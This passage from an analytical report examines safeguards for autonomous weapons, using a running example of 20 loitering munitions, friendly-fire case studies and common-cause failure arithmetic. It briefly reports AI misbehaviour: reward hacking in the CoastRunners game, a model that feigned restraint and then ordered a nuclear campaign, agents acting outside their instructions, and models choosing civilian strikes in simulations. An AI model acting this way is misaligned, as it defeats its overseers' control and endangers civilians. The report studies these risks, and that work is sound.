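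The Senate Armed Services Committee has approved its version of the defence bill, but the bill does not appear to have become law by early December. The House and Senate must first agree on a single text, and they may soften or drop any of these provisions.

### Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not specify a procedure or require states to publish the result. The United States is not a party, but its policy requires legal reviews, and the directive extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

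Lawyers generally begin by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. They also ask whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as the law requires. The 20 munitions raise few problems on the first two questions, since their warheads are ordinary explosives. Whether their users can direct them at launchers depends almost entirely on the classifier, so the lawyer needs test results for each condition as well as a technical drawing. A sensible review might conclude that the munitions are lawful over open desert in daylight, that the evidence for snow is too poor, and that nobody should use them near a town.

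A review of a rifle can remain valid for decades because the rifle stays the same. If the munitions' developer retrains the classifier every month, the original review will describe a version that has since been replaced. If each new version has a 5% chance of introducing a serious confusion that the lawyers never considered, the chance of at least one such version within a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. Within two years it is about 71%.

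Twelve full reviews a year would exhaust the lawyers and probably turn the reviews into a formality. The lawyers could instead approve an exact software version for stated conditions, and specify tests that later versions must pass. An update that passed could go into service. The lawyers would review any update that failed, and any plan to use the munitions somewhere new. The tests would not show whether the software mistakes a vehicle missing from the test pictures for a target, so the lawyers would also need records from service. This scheme could not cover a weapon that learned during its flight. The Red Cross goes further and wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

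### Britain and NATO

The British defence ministry published its main rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. They cover all AI in defence, from weapons to office software, and require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for its ethical use. Britain is also bound by Article 36. Its 2022 AI policy rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as flexible as the American one.

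The British rules have a wider scope than the American ones. JSP 936 would apply to a British program that recommended targets for the munitions, which the American directive does not cover. The American rules are more specific about autonomous weapons, with named officials, two fixed decision points and a list of changes that require a new review. A country with no rules of its own could usefully combine the British scope with the American procedure.

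NATO's members adopted principles of responsible use in 2021, including lawfulness, accountability, reliability and "governability", roughly the ability to detect unintended consequences and switch a system off. But NATO does not license its members' weapons. If American and British units fought together and only the Americans had approved the munitions, the British would still need to satisfy their own lawyers before launching them, and the coalition's rules of engagement would have to account for the difference.

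### Limits that suppliers set

Companies can also restrict how customers use their software. Such restrictions are policy limits set outside the chain of command, and in 2026 they led to an open dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

On 9 January, Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic then rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company, including designating it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

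Anthropic's argument about weapons mainly concerned reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that today's most advanced AI models were not reliable enough to run them. A manufacturer may well know more than its customers about how its product fails, which is why aircraft makers publish operating limits.

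The government argued that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how to use lawful tools, and that troops must not depend on a company that could withdraw one. NSPM-11 turned this into policy. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops rely on. It also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

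This concern is strongest when a supplier can interfere during operations. If a language model assigns the 20 munitions to parts of the box and the supplier can switch it off remotely, a billing dispute or a hacked account could disrupt an attack. The model might also refuse an order by itself, as the models in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone trials often did when told to leave the permitted zone. Those refusals were helpful, but a mistaken one might leave munitions circling over the wrong valley. A restriction that both sides agree on before fielding is much less risky, because planners know about it and can use other software.

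"Any lawful use" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the law of war does not prohibit autonomous weapons as such, and the senior reviews are required only by Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can waive them. Anthropic's restriction therefore covered uses that the law might permit. It is fair to ask whether a company should prevent such uses, since nobody elected it and it may not see how a classified program uses its model.

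Supplier restrictions are an unreliable way to protect civilians. A rule about Claude would not affect the munitions' classifier, which is a specialised image program. Where a restriction applies, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. Tests could, however, help to settle the dispute over reliability. If a supplier believes its model is unfit to select targets, independent testers could measure the model's errors and give the results to the officials who conduct the senior reviews.

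### The UN decision

On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

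This is less than the UN had hoped for. Just Security notes that the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026. But governments agreed on a characterisation of the weapons in September, so the experts can begin with what the weapons are allowed to do, without arguing again about how to characterise them.

The American rule on time and area would be a promising place to start. It requires a weapon to stop or ask for instructions when it reaches its limits. The United States already applies the rule to its own weapons, and testers can check compliance with it more easily than they can check "appropriate" human judgement. The rule would keep the 20 munitions inside their box, but protecting the drivers of crane lorries in the box would require a further rule about where such weapons may search.

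## Combining the limits so that they do not fail together

A rule about where the munitions may search would add another limit to the geofence, the classifier's threshold, the launch crew's checks and the operator's power to abort. Adding limits usually helps, but often by less than one would expect from their number, because some hazards may have no effective limit and one fault may defeat several limits that look separate.

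### Assigning limits to hazards

Boulanin and colleagues group limits into restrictions on the weapon, controls on its surroundings, and human supervision. After testing fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, they concluded that every foreseeable use needs a combination of these limits, though no single combination suits every case. They accept that a weapon that attacks only objects might not need a supervisor in a few narrow circumstances, if the other limits make it reasonably certain that no civilian is at risk.

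The surroundings are the hardest part to control for the 20 munitions. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and turn ships away from it, and an army can put fences and warning signs around a minefield. The commander can do neither in an enemy valley, and so can control the surroundings only by choosing the box and the time.

The table assigns limits to four hazards of the running example. Each limit has an owner, who must keep it working and be able to stop a launch if the limit fails.

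| Hazard | Limit | Owner | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Technical: attack only objects that score at least 0.95 | Programme manager | Results for each condition, on pictures the developer has never seen |
| | Procedural: hold the launch if there are more than four crane lorries | Launch crew's commander | Exercises in which testers hide a fifth lorry |
| | Policy: no use near towns | Headquarters that issues the rules of engagement | Comparison of past boxes with maps and traffic pictures |
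| Leaving the area | Technical: geofence with its inner margin | Programme manager | Flights straight at the edges and corners, in wind |
| | Procedural: a second person reads back the coordinates | Launch crew's commander | Drills with one wrong digit |
| | Policy: no attacks within 5 km of a border | Headquarters | Analysis of how far a faulty munition could fly |
| Attack after the situation has changed | Technical: permission to attack expires after three minutes without contact | Programme manager | Trials that cut the link at every stage, including mid-dive |
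| | Procedural: no launch on pictures more than 15 minutes old | Launch crew's commander | Timed exercises in which a refugee column enters the box |
| | Policy: attacks without a link only where nobody lives | Official who accepts the risk | Records of each acceptance and the population data behind it |
| Hostile interference | Technical: end the mission if two ways of estimating position disagree | Programme manager | Trials against jamming and false signals |
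| | Procedural: check for reports of jamming before launch | Launch crew's commander | Exercises against an opposing force that is free to adapt |
| | Policy: test again when the enemy changes its methods | The service that owns the weapon | Time between the first report of a new method and the new test |

Looking for evidence can show that a limit protects less than its owner thinks. For example, a munition whose geofence had failed completely would cross the 5 km border strip in under three minutes, so the strip protects the neutral country against small navigation errors but hardly at all against a munition that keeps flying.

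The table also shows that one launch crew carries out all four procedural limits. If the crew is exhausted, or the order to launch comes early, all four may fail together. Boulanin and colleagues cite research by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who recommend one person for each vehicle, one for each payload and an additional safety officer. For 20 munitions with one payload each, that makes 41 people, which would defeat much of the purpose of autonomy. But the reasoning is sound, because one person cannot watch the targets, the surroundings and the health of the machines at once. Even three people with separate jobs would be an improvement.

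### The assurance case

Officials have to judge whether all these limits are enough. An assurance case is a written argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Without one, officials may receive many test reports but no explanation of why they justify fielding the weapon.

The main claim might be that the munitions make fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000 sorties when they fly in clear daylight over a box that meets the launch conditions. This is supported by smaller claims that the munitions stay in the box, rarely mistake other vehicles for launchers, and stop attacking when they lose contact. Each smaller claim comes with its evidence, the reason the evidence supports it, and the assumptions that have to hold, such as that the enemy has no new decoys.

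A reviewer can first check whether the evidence concerns this software version and this kind of terrain, and then whether it would prove the claim if it were all correct. In the trials described earlier, testers flew 2,700 sorties in clear daylight. Even if every sortie had gone well, the results would only support an error rate below 1 in 900, narrowly missing the claimed 1 in 1,000.

Hazards missing from an assurance case are harder to find, because nothing in the document points to them. One useful method is to describe a plausible scenario in which every test result is true and the munitions still destroy a bus, perhaps one that has stopped beside a burning launcher to pick up the wounded. If the assurance case does not address that scenario, it is incomplete.

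The people who write an assurance case usually want the weapon approved, and may look mainly for evidence in its favour. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had an assurance case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. An official review later found that the case had missed the main dangers, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A reviewer from outside the programme, whose career does not depend on when the weapon enters service, is more likely to notice such an assumption.

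### Why independence matters

Many assurance cases contain the claim that several safeguards would all have to fail before anyone was hurt. Suppose three safeguards protect a crane lorry from being wrongly attacked, and each fails 1 time in 20. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in 8,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three. The chance that they fail together is then about

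P = βp + ((1 − β)p)³

where p is each safeguard's failure rate, 0.05, and β is the share of failures with a common cause, 0.1. The result is 0.005 + 0.00009, or about 1 in 200. That is 40 times worse than the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

Adding a fourth safeguard exposed to the same cause would barely reduce the chance that all of them fail together, from 1 in 196 to 1 in 200. Keeping three safeguards but cutting the share of each one's failures that comes from that cause from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,600. Spending money on separating the safeguards may therefore protect more people than spending it on another safeguard.

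This also affects the American method of counting the safeguards that remain after a software error. Three independent safeguards reduce a Catastrophic hazard to Low risk, but if one event can defeat all three, they should probably count as one, which would make the risk Serious.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or event defeats several safeguards at once. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) gives the example of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had backup generators in case it lost grid power, and walls about 9 metres high to protect against flooding. An earthquake cut the grid power and caused a wave more than 12 metres high, which flooded 12 of the 13 generators.

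Likely shared causes for the munitions include:

| Shared cause | What it could defeat | How to separate the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | The classifier and the operator, who both see the lorry through the same camera at dusk | Give the operator a picture from another aircraft |
| One false position signal | The geofence, the exclusion circles and the operator's map | Compare the position with landmarks or with the direction of the radio signal |
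| One wrong assumption, such as that nobody lives in the box | The choice of box, the exclusion circles and the commander's judgement of civilian harm | Have different staff check it against different data |
| One rushed schedule | The trials, the crew's training and the legal review | Let someone outside the programme delay fielding |

The false position signal is especially dangerous because every safeguard may appear to work. If it shifts the munitions' estimates of their position by 2 km, the geofence will keep them inside a box that is 2 km out of place. A third of the area they search will lie outside the approved box, and the 300 m circles meant to protect houses will cover empty fields instead.

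Although nobody can calculate β accurately for a new weapon, testers can cause a fault on purpose and count the safeguards that still work. For example, testers on a closed range could feed one munition a false position and learn in an afternoon whether the geofence and the operator's map fail together.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. In the first accident, early on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a radar-homing missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

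The battery could query an aircraft by radio through identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft answer automatically. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force inquiry, and the table sorts them by kind of limit.

| Limit | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Technical: rules for recognising a radar-homing missile | They covered missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
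| Technical: encrypted IFF reply | The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit |
| Technical: unencrypted IFF reply | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Procedural: the crew's decision to fire | The crew had about a minute, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system |
| Procedural: contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
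| Policy: rules of engagement for self-defence | They were not strict enough to protect a misidentified aircraft |
| Policy: flight routes and instructions | The routes did not allow for the batteries' positions, and the procedure for a failed IFF worked only if the aircrew knew it had failed |

The British findings suggest that the computer's identification, the IFF and the human decision were not independent safeguards, although Scharre counts them as such. The computer treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, and the crew then relied on the same missing reply when they checked the target. The late shipment of equipment was another shared cause of failure. It kept the crew from seeing the wider air picture, and the inquiry thought it might also have made the missing IFF codes harder to obtain.

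*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the Patriot crew that shot it down had acted within existing procedures and rules of engagement. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had complied, but listed the rules themselves among the causes. An inspection of the battery the day before would therefore have missed this cause if it had checked only for compliance.

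The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that IFF had performed very poorly and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. It also found that the Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, whereas in practice the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and nine enemy missiles required a Patriot response. The two shootdowns amount to about 1 in 20,500 sorties, which would count as Remote in the American matrix, but they were also two of the Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%.

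The Patriot's crews and software also shared a wrong assumption. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by the psychologist who led the Army's study of the human causes of the friendly fire, traces the Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard did not need to distinguish missiles from friendly jets. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Patriot's crews had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

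After the Tornado was lost, commanders left the Patriots in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This safeguard was meant to give people a chance to check again before firing. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. He intended only to prepare, but in automatic mode the order made the first available launcher fire. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

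The official account of this accident is less detailed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated launch procedures, but that its published summary gave no reason for the mistake. Hawley thinks there was no missile, and that the Patriot's interceptor found the jet with its own seeker while searching for one. Whichever account is right, the second look depended on an officer remembering which mode the batteries were in. A launcher that needed separate commands for "prepare" and "fire" would have been safer.

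The Air Force then barred the Patriots from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. Hawley points out that a missile attack often leaves too little time for such approval, so the rule effectively stopped the Patriots from defending against missiles. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that the Patriots needed to stop. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not go as planned.

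### When people misread good data

Having crews trust their computers less, as the Patriot accidents might suggest, is not enough, because crews can make mistakes even when their computers are correct. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers had correctly recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members, who were in the middle of a gun battle with Iranian boats, reported a fighter descending towards them.

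Boulanin and colleagues present this as a case of under-trust, in which operators ignore or override correct information. That seems only partly right, because the crew appear to have misread the data more than they distrusted it. They expected an attack. The ship's large displays also did not show altitude, so the crew had to track changes in altitude from numbers on smaller screens.

Telling operators to be more sceptical of the computer might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655. For the munitions, it would be safer to require both the software and the operator to approve each attack. An operator who expects launchers everywhere could then fail to stop a mistake by the classifier, but could not order an attack on a lorry that the classifier had correctly rejected. This rule would also let more launchers escape. If the classifier misses 5% of launchers and the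 operator wrongly rejects 10% of the rest, 14.5% will escape.

### Recent accidents

Aircraft are still at risk from friendly fire. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, and all six crew members survived, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). On 4 December, another American aircraft brought down a US F-16. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that a preliminary assessment attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting". These first accounts are too brief to show which safeguards failed.

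The US Navy has published much more about an accident in the Red Sea on 22 December 2024. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 that it had mistaken for a cruise missile as the jet was landing on the carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members ejected safely, and a second missile from the cruiser passed just behind another jet.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports the Navy's finding that the ship's IFF was faulty and the crew on duty did not know it. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been failing. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having trouble. If only one of these sources had deteriorated, the crew could have checked it against the others, but they had all deteriorated together.

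The Gettysburg had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and had no part in planning that day's air operations. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Rushed preparation is a shared cause because it makes the crew less able both to notice a fault and to deal with it. Investigators still held the captain responsible. They concluded that his decision was wrong given all the information available to him, and that action at several levels could have prevented it.

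After the accident, the Navy addressed both the crew's training and the equipment. It found that the IFF problem extended well beyond one cruiser, and told reporters that it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the accident to poor integrated training, backup and cohesion, and does not mention the faulty IFF. Someone who read only the summary might retrain the crew and leave the equipment alone.

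In April 2026, the YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft under development for the US Air Force, crashed shortly after take-off. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), the maker's review traced the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The aircraft was a total loss, but nobody was hurt, and flights resumed on 21 May after software changes.

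The same kind of mistake could make the munitions' runtime monitor fail. If the monitor and the search software both take the aircraft's weight from one stored value, an error in that value could spoil both the manoeuvre and the backup turn meant to correct it. Engineers should give the monitor its own source for such figures, or at least test it with a wrong value.

An Air Force officer quoted by Breaking Defense said the crash supported the programme's approach of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. That is reasonable when the test takes place over an empty desert. Testing there and arming only six of the 20 munitions are both consequence limits, meaning they limit the possible harm whatever the system does.

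### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so failures spread before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal", meaning that they are built into the system, not that they are frequent. His standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal stopped the cooling pumps, somebody had left a backup valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed.

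Hawley and Scharre both apply the idea to the Patriot. It fits the second shootdown fairly well, since interference, an ambiguous order and a forgotten setting combined within moments. But Hawley says that he warned the Army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, and that an Army investigator later told him his paper had predicted everything that happened. Since he had predicted the accidents 11 years earlier, they are weak evidence that nobody could have prevented them.

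Some organisations run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Hawley, following the researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, calls them "high-reliability organizations" and gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples. He does not think Patriot units have ever qualified.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has one of the best records. The Navy created it in 1963, after the submarine Thresher sank with 129 people aboard. In roughly the half-century before that, the Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since creating SUBSAFE, it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

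SUBSAFE covers only what keeps water out of a submarine and lets it recover from flooding. Somebody must produce objective evidence, such as a measurement or a test record, for each part and repair it covers. The engineers who set the technical requirements do not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule, and that manager cannot waive a requirement alone. Separate auditors check the work. Together, these rules make it harder for one rushed schedule to weaken every safeguard.

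SUBSAFE's success does not refute Perrow, because the programme deals with a narrow and stable problem. The danger from seawater stays the same, whereas an enemy will look for the munitions' weaknesses, and their classifier may change every month. SUBSAFE also does not prevent every accident. In 2005, the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at speed, killing one sailor, although the boat surfaced and reached port.

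A good reputation can also outlast the practices behind it. Carrier decks are on Hawley's list, but in May 2025 the Truman lost another F/A-18 when an arresting wire failed during a landing. U.S. Fleet Forces Command found that a part had malfunctioned and that poor maintenance, understaffing and insufficient training had contributed. It was the third jet lost on that deployment, counting the one the Gettysburg shot down.

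Perrow seems to be right that no combination of limits will bring the risk to zero, but the submarine record shows how far careful organisations can reduce it. An armed force could apply SUBSAFE's methods to the few munition functions that must always work, such as the geofence, the abort command and the disarming of the warhead. Certifying the classifier this way would be much harder, because nobody can produce a measurement showing that it will recognise every bus.

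The force could also loosen the coupling between the munitions by launching them four at a time and confirming what each group had hit before launching the next. An error common to all 20 would then cause at most four wrong attacks before somebody could stop the launches. Five groups flying for 40 minutes each would take more than three hours, and the enemy would have time to move its launchers. A commander might accept that delay the first time the munitions flew in a new region, and launch larger groups once analysts had confirmed the early results.

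## When a system does what its designers did not expect

Launching the munitions four at a time would limit the damage from a shared error even if nobody had foreseen it. There may be no other limit to stop an unforeseen failure, because most other limits are added to deal with a failure someone has already thought of. For example, engineers add a geofence because a munition might stray, and crews count crane lorries because the classifier confuses them with launchers.

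### Where unexpected behaviour comes from

One source of unexpected behaviour is a situation that designers left out of their tests. Scharre describes eight American F-22 fighters whose computers shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, nearly destroying the aircraft. Everyone involved knew about the date line, but no test had shown how crossing it would affect the software. The munitions might have a similar fault in the clock that stops them attacking after 30 minutes. If the clock restarts at midnight, a munition launched at 23:50 could calculate a negative flight time at 00:21 and remain able to attack until its fuel ran out. Snow and decoys are easier to deal with because testers can list them as conditions to test.

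Software can also achieve a goal in a way its designers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI described software that it had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The software earned points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI had assumed that software that scored well would also win the race. The boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, but still scored about 20% more than human players did on average. If engineers trained the munitions' search software in simulation by rewarding each sighting of a launcher, the software might learn to fly a munition back and forth over one launcher, collecting a reward on every pass. It would then leave the rest of the box unsearched while staying within the geofence and the time limit.

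Two systems that each work as intended can behave badly together. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a book about flies. The first seller's software regularly set its price at 0.9983 times the second's, and the second seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the more expensive copy reached $23.7 million before somebody intervened. Neither rule looks dangerous alone, and the sellers could not have tested each other's software.

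Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other in ways that neither side intended. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a machine patrolling a border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. If the other side's machine also returned fire, the exchange could grow before anyone on either side had decided to fight. Machines on the same side can also disrupt one another. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a swarm in which one hacked aircraft behaves oddly, its neighbours take defensive measures, and those measures make the neighbours look suspicious to the rest. The mechanism is plausible, but Sahoo reports no real case of it.

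The newest source of unexpected behaviour is planning by language-model agents. Such an agent breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as databases or sensors to carry them out, and revises its plan as results come in. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, gives the example of a commander who asks which of several lorries holds a hostage. The agent works out an answer from all the available sensor data and can redirect sensors to collect more. No one can review the steps in advance because the agent chooses them as it works.

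In a simulated nuclear crisis described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played a national leader and built a reputation for restraint over 18 turns. On the final turn, facing defeat at a deadline, it ordered a large nuclear campaign, which it described as controlled and strictly limited. The rival model had just predicted a conventional attack. AI developers also reported in 2026 that agents had acted outside their instructions during testing and internal use.

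### The argument from foresight

These cases support a general argument against relying on limits:

1. People write limits on behaviour to stop failures that they foresee.
2. Some failures are ones that nobody foresees.
3. Some harmful behaviour will therefore escape the limits.

The date-line accident makes the second premise hard to deny, but the first is too broad. A geofence turns a munition back whether it strayed because of wind, a software fault or a plan that no engineer would have thought of. Engineers only have to foresee that a munition might leave the permitted area, whatever the cause.

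The conclusion still holds in a narrower form. The limits fail to stop harmful behaviour if nobody listed the bad outcome, or if something unexpected disables the limit itself, as the midnight fault would. They also fail if no independent sensor can detect the behaviour, as with wrong identifications. Scharre cites experiments in which image classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that they had recognised animals or other objects in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines, so a confidence threshold of 0.95 would not have prevented an attack on any of them.

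The usual reply is that consequence limits work without anyone having to predict the system's behaviour. If the crew arms only six munitions, the system can make at most six attacks, whether its unexpected behaviour comes from a bad classifier, a hacker or a cause nobody has identified. The crew can check the number of armed munitions, the warhead size and the fuel load on the ground without understanding the software.

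A small strike can still do great political harm. One warhead that hit a neutral country's border post, or a car carrying foreign negotiators, could widen a war more than six hits on crane lorries would. Scharre is particularly concerned about reusable armed drones in a crisis. Nobody can recover a Harpy after launch, so launching one is a decision to use force. But a government might send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting had begun. If the drone could choose its own targets, it could in effect start the war. It might attack a legitimate type of target when no leader wanted any attack.

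Limiting how far a weapon can fly answers part of this objection. A munition with a range of 72 km can fly 96 km with a wind of 10 metres a second behind it, so a fuel limit alone protects a neutral country only if the launch site is more than 96 km from the border. With ten minutes of fuel, that distance falls to 24 km, but a munition launched 9 km from its box would use half its fuel getting there. No fuel limit protects the negotiators if they drive through the box. When a single wrong strike would be unacceptable, the only adequate way to limit the consequences may be not to launch any weapon that can choose its own targets.

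### Damage before people regain control

Scharre's 2016 paper offers a way to compare weapons without predicting how they will fail. He divides risk into the probability that a system stops doing what its operator intended and its "damage potential", the damage it could do before people regained control or it stopped by itself. Damage potential depends on the weapon's power, number of shots, speed and reach, and on the time people need to notice and correct a failure. Because copies of a weapon can share a flaw, he would add up the damage potential of all copies in use at once.

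He illustrates this with weapons that home in on radar. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, while a Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find a wrong target, though it could still hit only one. A fully autonomous drone with several missiles could keep firing at wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a person had to approve each shot, the drone might still make the first mistake, but the person could refuse the rest.

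This argument depends on the person noticing the mistake, and Scharre specifies an operator who has enough information to judge. He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a weapon under human control. But thousands of copies of a program could all make the same mistake together, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers because people tend to make different mistakes. He also doubts that engineers can accurately predict how often complex systems will fail, which is a good reason to limit the damage from failures as well as their probability.

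The same reasoning gives numbers for the munitions. Suppose they share a flaw that makes them attack an unforeseen lookalike, perhaps a farm machine with a raised arm. Each munition meets one at random every m minutes on average, and the operator halts all N munitions after t minutes. The expected number of wrong attacks is

N × (1 − e^(−t/m))

If m is 10 and t is 5, each munition has a 39% chance of attacking wrongly before the halt. On average, about 8 of 20 munitions would do so, compared with fewer than 2 if the force had released only four.

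| Time until the halt | 20 released, all armed | 20 released, 6 armed | 4 released, all armed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 minutes | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 minutes | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| No halt in 40 minutes | 19.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |

It may be optimistic to assume a halt five minutes into the search, because the operator might learn of the flaw only from the first wrong attack. That attack comes after an average of 30 seconds with 20 armed munitions and two and a half minutes with four. If the halt comes five minutes after the first attack, the expected totals rise to about 8.5 with 20 munitions and 2.2 with four. However, several munitions may find the same farm machine, which would lower the totals.

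Releasing only four munitions rather than 20 makes it more likely that they will miss a launcher. Suppose each camera sweeps a strip 200 m wide. A munition then covers 14.4 square kilometres in 40 minutes, so four cover 1.6 times the area of the box and 20 cover eight times that area. If their paths are random, the chance that at least one passes over a given launcher is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the area they cover divided by the area of the box. This chance is 80% for four munitions and over 99.9% for 20.

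The difference is greater when time is short. If friendly aircraft will arrive in ten minutes, four munitions have a 33% chance of finding a given launcher by then, and 20 have an 86% chance. Four munitions also cannot destroy five launchers. Releasing 20 but arming only six is a reasonable compromise. The group finds launchers as quickly as it would if all 20 were armed, but an armed munition must then reach them. Releasing four makes more sense when the aircraft can wait.

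### Language models in military decisions

The munitions' classifier has one narrow task and cannot devise a plan. But the Pentagon also wants AI for broader work. In its January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by Davidovic, it promised to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic also reports a $100 million prize for software that would let commanders direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

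Researchers have mostly tested language models for military decision-making in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the early results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models make military and foreign-policy decisions for rival countries. All five tended to escalate at first, and most of them sometimes chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models.

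*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied which targets language models choose in simulated conflicts. In each of 90 simulations, one model played six countries for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions per country each turn from a list of 30. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Google's Gemini-2.5 chose at least one of these five in 16.7% of its simulations, OpenAI's GPT-4o in about a third, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%.

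Even LLaMA-3.1 averaged only 3.47 civilian strikes per conflict, little more than 1% of the maximum of 252 actions. But a commander would care about the total over the whole conflict. The menu may also have encouraged such strikes by listing them. Removing them would be an easy technical limit, but only for systems that choose from a menu rather than write their own plans.

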